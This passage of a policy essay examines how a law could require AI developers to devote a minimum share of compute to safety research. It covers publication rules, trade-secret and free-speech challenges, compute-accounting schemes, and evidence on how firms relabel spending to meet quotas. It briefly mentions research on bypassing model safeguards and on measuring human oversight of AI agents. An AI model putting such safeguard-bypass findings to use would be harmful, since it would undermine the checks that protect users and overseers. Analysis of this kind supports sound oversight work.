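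The line has held up fairly well, with exceptions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, reported that the directive relieved academics but argued that it and its cover memo left a loophole for further control. The directive also lets Congress override the policy by statute. By 2001, Congress had moved all satellites, including those built for research, out of the Commerce Department's control, a change that COGR, an association of research universities, complained about. The directive itself remained in force. In June 2008, the Department of Defense sent the armed services a memo on the same policy, *Contracted Fundamental Research*, which the Association of American Universities announced as a reaffirmation.

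This is good evidence that institutions can apply a publication test for decades, but weaker evidence that the test would work for a safety floor. NSDD-189 covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories, where researchers want to publish because their careers depend on it. It also separates open research from secret research, rather than safety research from capability research, so a university paper on cheaper ways to train models would pass easily.

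The word "ordinarily" would also cause trouble, because it refers to what people in a field usually do, and AI companies' publishing habits have changed a great deal since 2020. Stanford's version refers instead to research whose results are "to be shared broadly", which depends on the plan for each project. A developer could change its plans after receiving credit, so a safety floor should count compute only once the results are public.

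### Hazardous findings

Publishing some safety research could hurt people. A study of how to bypass a model's safeguards may contain instructions for bypassing them, and a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may include correct answers.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points to a precedent in nuclear physics. Around the start of the Second World War, physicists began to withhold papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. If a law had required those physicists to publish, Germany's programme might have gone differently.

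Auditors can approve redactions, but Lifland and colleagues' example of an exception protects a company's architecture, so a drafter would have to add danger to the public as a separate ground for redaction. A company could still publish that it had found a way past its safeguards, how often the method worked and how it fixed the problem, while giving the method itself only to the government and to other developers whose models might be vulnerable.

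This reply doesn't cover findings that are dangerous because they advance capability. If a safety team discovers a training method that makes agents much better at hacking, the instruction to publish all capability progress would force the auditors to release it. The law should instead let the company keep the method secret if it gives up credit for the project. This would also be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, because the company would remain free to publish. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat compulsory secrecy for AI research as a "classic prior restraint", which is presumptively unconstitutional.

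A law that protects researchers shouldn't require publication. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw and tells only the developer has behaved responsibly, but would lose her protection under such a requirement.

### Help to foreign competitors

Chinese developers could read the published research as easily as American ones. Lifland and colleagues believe that much of China's progress comes from copying the behaviour of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. This strengthens the objection, because it suggests that Chinese companies would make good use of the research.

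The AI Futures Project also favours "total research transparency", under which nearly all AI research would be public, but as part of an agreement between the United States and China. The METR employee on Planned Obsolescence would welcome it, but accepts that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead. For a purely American law, Lifland and colleagues limit the requirement to safety research. They add that how much the United States would lose by publishing depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway, and American developers are far from secure against a foreign government. Americans should also want Chinese developers to copy safety methods.

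These replies are reasonable for research with little capability spillover. But in their own modelling, Lifland and colleagues assume that a 25% safety share would advance capability as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research, the same one-fifth ratio that Gan assumes. A publication rule would give companies less reason to seek capability progress, but it would let every developer in the world use whatever progress they made. This may be acceptable under a floor. Under a cap on capability research, published work with large spillover could speed up AI more than the same work done in secret, so publication alone shouldn't be enough for an exemption.

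### Trade secrets

In *xAI v. Bonta*, the leading American case on compulsory AI disclosure, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and forces it to speak, which the First Amendment limits.

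In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" in his order. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

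The trade-secret claim depends partly on whether a company, when it developed the information, could reasonably have expected to keep it secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law applies retroactively to models released since January 2022, which could help xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries without apparent difficulty, so the law may not require anyone to reveal a valuable secret.

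A safety floor would be stronger on the first point if it applied only to future research, because a company would know before each project that it would have to publish the results, and could do its most secret work on other compute. It would be weaker on the second point, because it would require companies to publish code and detailed findings, which are worth much more to a rival than a summary of data sources.

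The usual legal precautions would also undermine the incentive. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. But a useful capability finding that nobody else knows is a trade secret almost by definition. If a safety floor included the same exception, developers could redact the findings that the rule is meant to make public. Having companies report to a regulator instead of the public, another common precaution, would remove the deterrent because their rivals would learn nothing.

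A drug-pricing case may affect how far legislatures can go in requiring companies to disclose information. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug industry's claim that an Oregon law on disclosing price information took its trade secrets. The industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Morgan (2026) reports in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that in June the court asked for the federal government's views before deciding whether to hear the case. He considers such requests a sign of interest.

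### Compelled speech

The free-speech claim is the more serious threat. Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, but he wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of that claim as the case develops. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could nullify disclosure laws well beyond AB 2013.

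*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests American courts use for laws that force companies to disclose information. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, such as advertising, the *Central Hudson* test requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and don't impose an undue burden.

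Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because information about training data helps customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, partly because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit has been stricter with laws that require companies to give opinions. It blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that the law made them "opine on" harmful content.

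A safety floor could be challenged on both counts. A paper on how a toy model adds two numbers doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot, so a court may not treat it as commercial speech. Safety research also contains judgements, such as whether a model that gave a false answer was deceiving its user. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A drafter could require companies to publish their code, measurements and experimental set-ups, and leave the conclusions to them. That would still give rivals most of what they need to copy a capability finding.

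An order to publish training code might count as compelled speech, or only as a demand for business records. Mark and Scher describe a 1990s case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a district court treated an academic's encryption software as speech. The decision isn't binding, and later courts have considered how far a program expresses ideas and how far it simply performs a function.

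Defenders of disclosure laws reply that the public needs the information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in the appeal, argues that large AI companies control what people can learn about their systems and that transparency laws help users make informed decisions. That argument applies better to research on the models people use than to basic science. To defend a safety floor, the government would probably have to rely instead on its interest in preventing companies from passing off capability research as safety work. It would then have to show why confidential audits weren't enough, and Lifland and colleagues' rival version would be evidence against its case.

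A tax credit carries less risk. The one that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed also requires publication, but a company that wants to keep its findings secret can choose not to claim it. A floor with the donation option could offer some of the same freedom, since a developer that objected to publishing could give its compute away instead. A court might decide that such a law doesn't force anyone to speak, or it might treat the donation as a very high fee for staying silent. The appeal over AB 2013 is unlikely to settle that question, because the California law offers no such alternative.

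## Counting mixed work and shared costs

After a law defines safety research, a developer under a safety floor still has to express its work as a single percentage. The same work can come out as 4% or 12%, depending on what the company counts, what it divides by, and how it treats projects that are only partly about safety.

### Money, staff or compute

Money is the easiest unit to audit because companies already keep accounts. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. The filing gave this split as an estimate, even though mistakes in a securities filing can be very expensive.

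A developer could also raise its reported share by choosing which chips to charge to which team. Suppose it uses 10 million chip-hours on safety research at $4 an hour, under a short-term contract, and 90 million on capability research at $2. Safety research then gets 10% of the chip-hours but 18% of the money.

Staff time is a better unit for research that needs people more than chips, such as mathematical work on what it would mean for a model to be honest. But outsiders can see very little of it. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, broke down spending at three AI companies, it couldn't separate staff costs for Anthropic. Counting staff time would also require timesheets for everyone who does both qualifying and other research, and it would leave out the growing share of the work done by AI agents.

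Compute is also fairly easy to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But old chips do less work per hour than new ones. If a safety team gets a quarter of the chip-hours, all on chips that do a third as much work per hour as everyone else's, it has only 10% of the company's computing capacity. A law therefore needs official conversion ratios between chips, which the regulator should set.

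The law should also count the compute a developer uses rather than the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the two because some developers mostly rent capacity from other companies. A floor based on ownership would require very little of them.

I think compute is the best unit for a floor, but it favours safety research that uses a lot of chips. Three people who spend a year on a theoretical result might add almost nothing to the total. A small separate floor for staff time would give developers a reason to keep paying such researchers, but it would add the work of keeping timesheets.

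### How a company would report its compute

Larsen and Dean, who proposed the cap on capability research, have the most detailed scheme for producing the figures. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | What else the company logs |
| --- | --- |
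| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and data, which agent started it, and which jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any AI research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the amount of text, and which jobs it monitors |

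The company would also keep transcripts of what its models read and wrote, except where it has promised a customer not to retain the data.

The links between jobs would help a lot with mixed work. If a safety researcher asks a coding agent to run an experiment and the agent starts 40 other jobs, an inspector could follow the links to see whether any of those jobs helped train the next commercial model.

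The company would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using both AI classifiers and people. It would convert all chip-hours into a common unit and estimate how much capacity was idle. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the result about every two weeks. Each report would give the split, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear.

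The first reports would go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Larsen and Dean want to move them to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures, as soon as possible. They expect companies would then check themselves more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

An outside auditor would verify each report. According to Lifland, auditors must check that the compute they can see is split as the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would withstand a company with a strong incentive to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 25% for safety research might really be at 19%. An error of that size may be small enough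 to show whether a company has greatly slowed its capability research, but it would make an exact floor hard to enforce.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The 6% estimate for safety work comes from this report and covers the week of 13–20 July. EconoTimes reports that about 12% of research compute went to AI-driven research and development that same week. These two categories could overlap, since one describes the subject of the work and the other describes who did it. If an agent tests a deception detector on its own, that work could belong in both.

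A single week is also a weak basis for judging a developer, because safety's share would look smaller than usual if that week fell during a large training run. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these measures, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. That would make the figures more credible, but the evaluators would still need a definition of "safety work".

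### One company, six percentages

Larsen and Dean illustrate their report with an imaginary company that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, 64% for capability research and 4% for other research. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds into training. They describe this 2% as part of the 19%, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is separate.

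If all of the "other research" is safety research, the company's safety share could be any of these:

| What counts as safety | Measured against | Safety share | Points to relabel to reach 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other research | All compute | 4% | 21 |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | 19 |
| Other research | Research compute | 5.9% | 13 |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 17 |
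| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% | 10 |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute | 11.8% | 9 |

The last column shows how much capability research the company would have to relabel as safety research to report 25% without changing any of its work. Each point is 1% of the company's total compute. If the law defines the percentage as a share of all compute, the company must relabel 21 of its 64 points of capability research, or about a third. If the law defines it as a share of research compute, the company must relabel only 13, or about a fifth.

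The bottom row is probably a drafting error. The law would count classifiers as safety work but leave them out of the total it divides by, so the company could raise its percentage just by running more of them. Anything a law counts towards the required share should also be in the total.

If the law asked developers to "dedicate" compute to safety, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023, a developer could assign its idle chips to its safety team and report, for example, 11% of its compute as dedicated to safety, even if the team never switched those chips on. A floor should count only the compute that a project uses.

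The base also affects where the extra compute comes from. If the law measures safety research against all compute, the company needs 21 more points of it, whether it takes them from customers or from capability research. If the law measures against research compute, the company needs 13 more points if it takes them from capability research, but about 17 if it takes them from customers, because moving customer compute into safety research makes the base larger.

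It isn't obvious that a law should push companies to cut capability research this way. In Gan's economic model, taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but customers get better AI later. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers early on brings the probability of catastrophe within one percentage point of its level under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A legislature that accepted the model's assumptions could let companies choose where the compute comes from, while one that wanted to slow AI down would prefer the research base.

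A company could meet a floor based on research compute without doing any more safety research. If it kept its 4 points of safety research and cut capability research from 64 points to 12, safety would make up 4 of 16 points, or 25%, of its research compute. It could also reach 25% by relabelling 52 points of capability research as "product development for customers", without changing the work or claiming that any of it was safety research.

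Larsen and Dean's slowed-down version of the same company spends 19% of its compute on capability research and 11% on other research. The other research is 37% of its research compute, far above a 25% floor. If the floor applied to all compute instead, the company would break the law even though it had cut its capability research by more than two-thirds.

For a law meant to produce more safety research, all compute in use is the safer base because the company can't shrink it by relabeling any of it.

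### The 80% rule

Some projects mix experimentation with other work. The US research credit covers these if at least 80% of the project's research activities are part of a process of experimentation. *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the company to measure that share by cost or on another reasonable basis, as long as it is consistent. If the project reaches 80%, the rest counts too, unless it fails the basic test for research costs or falls under an exclusion.

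In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker lowers the hood of a car to save fuel. This changes the airflow to the engine and the cooling system, so engineers have to model and test several designs. That experimental work makes up 85% of the project, but the carmaker can count the whole project.

If a safety floor counted projects the same way, a developer could fill its quota with projects that were 80% safety research and 20% capability research. It would report 25% of its compute as safety research, but only 20% of its compute would go to safety research.

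Rounding up can inflate a company's figure only so far, because each project still has to be mostly about safety. The company in Larsen and Dean's example has 4 points of safety research, so it could add one point of capability research and report 5%, but it couldn't reach 25% by rounding up. If it set out to comply honestly, though, it would need 16 more points of real safety research to reach 25%, instead of 21.

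A law would overstate safety work even more if it rounded up both projects and employees' time. According to Swanson Reed, a tax consultancy, a company can count an employee's whole salary if she spends at least 80% of her time on qualifying research, but only the actual share if she spends less. Suppose a law required a minimum share of staff costs to go to safety research and rounded up at 80% for both projects and employees. It could then give full credit for someone who spent 80% of her time on projects that were 80% about safety, which is only 64% of her time. A company that reported 25% of its staff costs as safety research could therefore be spending only 16% on it.

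The result also depends on what the 80% is a percentage of. The shipbuilder that lost its claim in the Seventh Circuit had counted parts of a ship instead of research activities. According to Tax Notes' *Tanker, Dry Dock Development Not Qualified for Research Credits* (2021), it argued that more than 80% of each vessel's elements differed from those of earlier vessels. An AI company could similarly count experiments. If nine small experiments study deception and a tenth trains a better coding agent, 90% of the experiments are about safety, but the tenth may use nearly all the chip-hours. Under a compute floor, the test should therefore count chip-hours.

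### Shrinking back

Without another rule, a project with 79% qualifying work would earn nothing. Section 41 avoids this with its "shrinking-back" rule. If a whole product fails the test, the company applies the test to the most significant part of it, then to a smaller part, until something passes or nothing is left. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a firm that develops a new carburettor for a motorcycle and modifies the engine to fit. If the work on the engine as a whole fails the test, the work on the carburettor may still qualify.

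Another example involves software and is closer to AI research. A manufacturer installs a commercial system to track its orders and inventory, and spends most of the project choosing among standard templates, which isn't experimentation. It also tries several new algorithms for keeping the new system's data synchronised with an old system's. The synchronisation work qualifies even though the project as a whole does not.

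A developer that builds a new model will do some real safety research along the way. A safety law should let the developer count that research without counting the model.

Section 41's rule only helps the taxpayer. Shrinking back can qualify part of a failed project, but officials can't use it to remove part of a project that passed. A developer could therefore choose its boundaries to get the most from both rules. For example, a project with 50 units of safety research and 50 of capability research fails as a whole. But if the developer draws a smaller boundary around all the safety research and 12.5 units of the capability research, that part is exactly 80% safety research, and the developer can count all 62.5 units.

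A floor could narrow a project to its qualifying part without rounding that part up to the whole. The company would take the project in its written plan, remove any jobs that served another purpose, and count the rest. Larsen and Dean's log would make this fairly practical for compute, because it records each job separately. A rough threshold made more sense for the research credit, which was designed for companies that may have little more than payroll records and invoices.

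### When nobody can separate the work

Logs don't help when a single training run serves both purposes. Suppose a run would take 100 million chip-hours without honesty exercises and 106 million with them, and the exercises make up a fifth of the training tasks. The company would get credit for about 21 million chip-hours of safety work if the law counted by share of tasks, but only 6 million if it counted the added chip-hours.

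The extra cost seems right for a floor, because it is what the company gave up for safety. The rest of the run would have happened anyway. If adding the exercises cost nothing, the company would get no credit, but it would also need little persuading to add them. The weakness is that someone must estimate how long the run would have taken without the exercises, and the company knows far more about this than the regulator does.

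A flat rate would be simpler. Section 41 has one for software that a company uses both for its own administration and to deal with customers or other outsiders. The law presumes that such software is mainly for internal use, so it must pass the stricter test. The company can separate any part that only outsiders use. If it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use of the rest, it can count 25% of the research spending on the rest without passing the stricter test.

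The order of these steps is worth copying: presume that mixed work is capability research, let the company separate what it can, and apply a fixed rate to the remainder. The numbers are too generous for this purpose, because a project that was 10% safety research would earn credit for 25%. If half of the capability research in Larsen and Dean's example, or 32 percentage points, came from such projects, the company could claim 8 points of it as safety research and raise its reported safety share from 4% to 12%. When a law sets a floor for safety research, the flat rate shouldn't be higher than the share of safety research a project needs to qualify for that rate.

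Under a cap on capability research, Larsen and Dean would count mixed work entirely as capability research. A law that also had a floor for safety research could apply the extra-cost rule to the floor and full counting to the cap, so some compute would count fully toward the cap but add little toward the floor. This is a little harsh on companies, but it removes most of their incentive to argue about what percentage of mixed work is safety research.

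A law that protects researchers from prosecution shouldn't divide a project into qualifying and non-qualifying shares. A charge of computer intrusion can't be divided that way, so the protection has to cover the whole project or none of it.

### The medical loss ratio

American health insurers have faced a rule much like a safety floor since January 2011. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend a minimum share of the premiums they collect on medical care and on improving its quality. According to JA Benefits, an insurance adviser, the minimum is 85% for insurance sold to large employers and 80% for insurance sold to small employers and individuals. States can set higher minimums. The share an insurer spends this way is called its medical loss ratio.

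*Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the top of the fraction as the insurer's claims plus its spending on activities that improve quality. Claims are relatively easy to check because they come with bills from doctors and hospitals, but an insurer can gain by relabelling other spending as quality improvement. Leaving aside some adjustments, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums from large employers and $830 million in claims is $20 million short. It could make up the difference by spending another $20 million on patients or by describing $20 million of administrative work as quality improvement.

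The regulation on this category, *Activities that improve health care quality* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is meant to prevent that by requiring an activity to pass several tests. The insurer must design the activity to improve health quality and to make good outcomes more likely in objectively measurable and verifiable ways. The activity must benefit the insurer's own customers, though it can also help other people if that costs nothing extra. It must rest on evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice or the criteria of a recognised professional or official body. Its primary aim must be on a list that includes better health outcomes, fewer hospital readmissions, patient safety and wellness.

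An AI law could borrow this structure, but probably not the requirement for accepted evidence. Medicine has decades of clinical trials and professional guidelines to refer to, but much AI safety research tests whether a method works at all. A study of how a toy model represents lies, for example, would not meet the requirement.

The most useful part for a drafter is the exclusion of activities "designed primarily to control or contain costs". A nurse who helps someone manage at home after leaving hospital may save the insurer the cost of a second stay, but her work can still count because its main aim is the patient's health. A programme designed mainly to save the insurer money is excluded even if some patients benefit. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude work designed primarily to improve a product or its sales, but allow safety research that happened to do so. This is the "dominant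 purpose" test again, and inspectors would have the same trouble with close cases.

The regulation treats different kinds of mixed spending differently. If only part of a nurses' telephone line improves quality, the insurer counts only that part. For several years, insurers could also count up to 0.3% of premiums for the cost of adopting new medical billing codes, which helped with both quality and administration. An AI law could set a similar limit for costs such as building the logs themselves, which would help safety teams but would be needed anyway for the company to comply.

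Activities that the regulation doesn't mention don't count unless the health secretary approves them. That makes the list fairly strict, but officials still have to interpret it. *Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) for Medicaid Managed Care Organizations (MCOs)*, guidance from CMS, the agency that runs the scheme, allows some insurers to count the cost of making their data systems work with other people's, if the spending meets the usual criteria. What counts can also depend on the programme. Ordinary insurers can't count fraud prevention as quality improvement, but the rule for Medicare drug plans on FindLaw includes it. A company that sold both kinds of insurance could therefore count fraud prevention for one but not the other.

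Insurers that miss the minimum owe their customers rebates. According to CHIRblog, a health insurance blog, these depend on a three-year average, so one unusual year doesn't decide the result. AI developers would need some averaging too, because a large training run might take most of their chips for a month. But three years is too long when a company's capacity can double in one. If a developer had 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, and gave safety research 45%, 20% and 10%, the average of its yearly shares would be 25%, but only 18% of its compute over the three years would have gone to safety. The law should divide total safety compute by total compute for the whole period, and one year would probably be long enough.

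A more basic problem with any spending minimum is that it can discourage savings. If the nurse prevents a $20,000 hospital stay, the insurer's claims fall by $20,000 and its ratio gets worse. Likewise, a safety team that found a way to run its experiments on half the chips would lower the company's safety share. Ideally, the team would use the spare chips for more experiments, but a company trying only to comply could just as well keep using the wasteful method.

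### Costs that everyone shares

Some of a developer's costs don't belong to any project. The government last amended the insurance rule in May 2022, and since then the rule has covered only spending "directly related" to improving quality. An insurer would have trouble counting a share of its office rent or its chief executive's salary under that wording.

The same restriction would prevent much creative accounting at an AI company. Suppose a developer's direct spending is $10 million on safety research and $70 million on capability research, and it spends another $20 million on data storage and software that both teams use. If it counts only direct spending towards the floor but keeps the shared costs in the base, its safety share is 10%. Dividing the shared costs in proportion to direct spending raises the share to 12.5%, and dividing them by headcount raises it to 15% if a quarter of the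 researchers work on safety. All three methods are defensible, so the law has to choose one. Counting only direct costs is the strictest and leaves the company with the least to argue about.

Training the main model that the company sells would be by far the largest shared cost. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example could count even a tenth of its capability research as safety research because its safety team studies the model, its reported safety share would rise from 4% to more than 10%.

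## Checking claims and catching relabelled work

Rules about mixed work and shared costs won't help much if a developer reports capability research as safety research and nobody notices. How much a regulator should spend on checking depends partly on how often companies would try this. Nobody has measured such relabelling for AI safety, but economists and tax officials have measured it for ordinary research.

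### A Chinese tax cut with a threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that cuts the income tax rate of "high-tech" firms to 15%. To qualify, a firm must spend at least a set share of its sales on research. Until 2008 the required share was 5% for every firm, and Chinese-owned firms normally paid tax at 33%. A reform then set the normal rate at 25% and made the required share depend on the firm's size.

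| Annual sales | Research needed, as a share of sales | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. It is 1 million yuan short of the 3% threshold. If it spends another million on research, or relabels a million yuan of other expenses as research, it saves about 10 million yuan in tax.

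The researchers had tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Without the tax cut, the number of firms should have changed smoothly as the research share rose. But many firms reported a share at or just above the threshold for their size, and they didn't cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008 and showed no clustering then. After the reform removed those rates, they clustered at 3% too. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the pattern.

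Clustering could mean that firms did more research or only that they relabelled other spending. Chinese accounting rules helped the researchers tell the difference, because firms report research as one item within administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel, equipment and similar costs. A firm that relabels travel as research will report lower travel costs, while a firm that does more research has no obvious reason to travel less. Non-research administrative costs dropped sharply at each threshold, and for large firms the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that firms understated their sales or moved costs from elsewhere in their accounts.

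Some of the drop could have causes other than relabelling. A firm might really cut its office budget to pay for research, or start recording research it had previously missed. The firms at the threshold may also have differed from those below it in other ways. So Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of the research reported by firms that responded to the tax cut. The other results hardly changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop was not due to relabelling.

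Firms varied widely around that average. A firm at the tenth percentile relabelled 4% of its reported research, and one at the ninetieth relabelled 42%. Firms with poor opportunities for research relabelled more. But the median firm also raised its real research by 16%, so the threshold did produce some of the research the government wanted.

### What this suggests for a safety floor

A safety floor creates the same kind of threshold. If the floor is 25%, a developer breaks the law by reporting 24.9% but complies by reporting 25%. If a quarter of the safety research in that 25% were relabelled work, the true share would be about 19%.

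That is a reasonable first guess, but the figure for AI could be higher because developers couldn't opt out of a safety floor. InnoCom was voluntary, and between half and two-thirds of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold chose not to. Firms that found real research difficult could keep paying the normal tax rate. But a safety floor would probably cover only a few developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them every year.

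Chen and colleagues also compared InnoCom's threshold with a tax credit similar to the American one. They measured how much tax revenue the government gave up for a given increase in real research, so a lower number is better. InnoCom scored about 2.5. The credit scored 0.15 with no relabelling, but 4.13 if firms relabelled 24% of what they reported. The two policies scored the same when relabelling under the credit was about 14%.

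The credit is worse at catching relabelled work because every firm can claim it, so inspectors have to cover many firms. A threshold lets the government concentrate its checks on the firms that apply. This advantage would mostly disappear if only a handful of AI developers could claim a credit, and would matter more if thousands of start-ups could.

An AI regulator could also copy the researchers' method and ask where the extra safety research came from. Suppose a developer's safety share of compute rises from 6% to 25% in the year the floor takes effect, while its "post-training" share falls by 19 points. The fall alone wouldn't prove relabelling, since a floor is meant to move compute from other work. The regulator would have to check whether the jobs, code and staff had also changed. It would need records from before the floor applied, so the law should make developers keep detailed compute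 records for a year beforehand.

### Britain's random checks

The cost of Britain's tax relief for research rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, according to HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC originally estimated that error and fraud took 3.6% of the relief in 2020–21. It then investigated a random sample of claims. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the estimate rose to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, and that about half of all claims broke the rules at least in part. For the small and medium-sized companies' scheme, the rate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

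*HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that HMRC completely rejected almost a third of the claims in its random sample because the companies had done no qualifying research. It also cites a 2022 Times investigation that found advisers encouraging dubious claims, including one for creating a vegan menu in a pub. But HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth of the claims it checked at random. The other errors may have been honest, or HMRC may have been unable to show that they were dishonest.

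HMRC doubled the number of staff who check research claims and set up an anti-abuse unit in July 2022. Since August 2023 every claim has needed a form with technical and financial details. HMRC's estimates have fallen a long way:

| Year | Estimated error and fraud | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
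| 2024–25 | About 5.3% | – |
| 2025–26 | About 5.3% | – |

The figure for 2022–23 comes from *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25* by the accountancy firm Cooper Parry, and the later ones come from *HMRC annual report 2025-26* by Azets, also an accountancy firm. In 2023–24 the rate was 11.1% in the scheme for smaller companies and 3.2% in the scheme that larger companies mainly use. Frontier developers are more like the larger companies, although the word "safety" gives them more room for argument than most engineering firms have.

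The checks probably caused part of the fall, but it is hard to know how much, because the government also changed the rules and made the relief for small companies less generous. The latest figures must be partly projections, because HMRC needs years to collect claims and finish its investigations. The number of small-company claims fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, and some of the companies that stopped claiming may have had valid claims but lacked the patience for the process.

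Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024) points out that HMRC began systematic analysis of error and fraud only with claims for 2020–21. The think tank's estimate of earlier losses is rough because it assumes that there was no error or fraud in 2013–14 and that the rate then rose steadily. An AI regulator that began random checks in the first year wouldn't need such assumptions.

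Because there are so few developers, the regulator would sample projects rather than companies. Suppose 15% of a developer's safety projects are relabelled. A random sample of 30 projects, about the number Larsen and Dean suggest describing in each report, would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A sample of 200 would reduce the margin to five points. If each investigation took an inspector three days, 200 investigations would take 600 working days, or nearly three inspectors for a year. This seems affordable for a company that spends billions on compute. The regulator should give large projects a higher chance of selection, because one mislabelled training run can matter more than 1,000 small experiments.

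### Approval, records and project lists

Sampling works better if the developer had to commit itself earlier. Approval in advance, as with the orphan-drug credit, is one way to require this. InnoCom had a form of advance approval, since firms had to apply for certification and pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues think these requirements may have limited relabelling, but they clearly didn't stop it. Officials certified whole firms rather than projects, and some of the criteria were weak. Firms could influence which of their products counted as high-tech, and tax officials had trouble checking how many employees had degrees. Approving each AI project separately would catch more relabelling, but the agency would need a large technical staff and researchers would have to wait for approval.

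Records made during the work are a cheaper way to check claims. The flour company and the shipbuilder that lost their US tax cases had done some testing, but couldn't document enough of it. Faking a year of laboratory notes used to take a lot of work. An AI agent can now write a plausible safety plan for any training run in seconds, with a harm, a hypothesis and two alternatives, so a regulator should pay close attention to when the developer wrote the plan.

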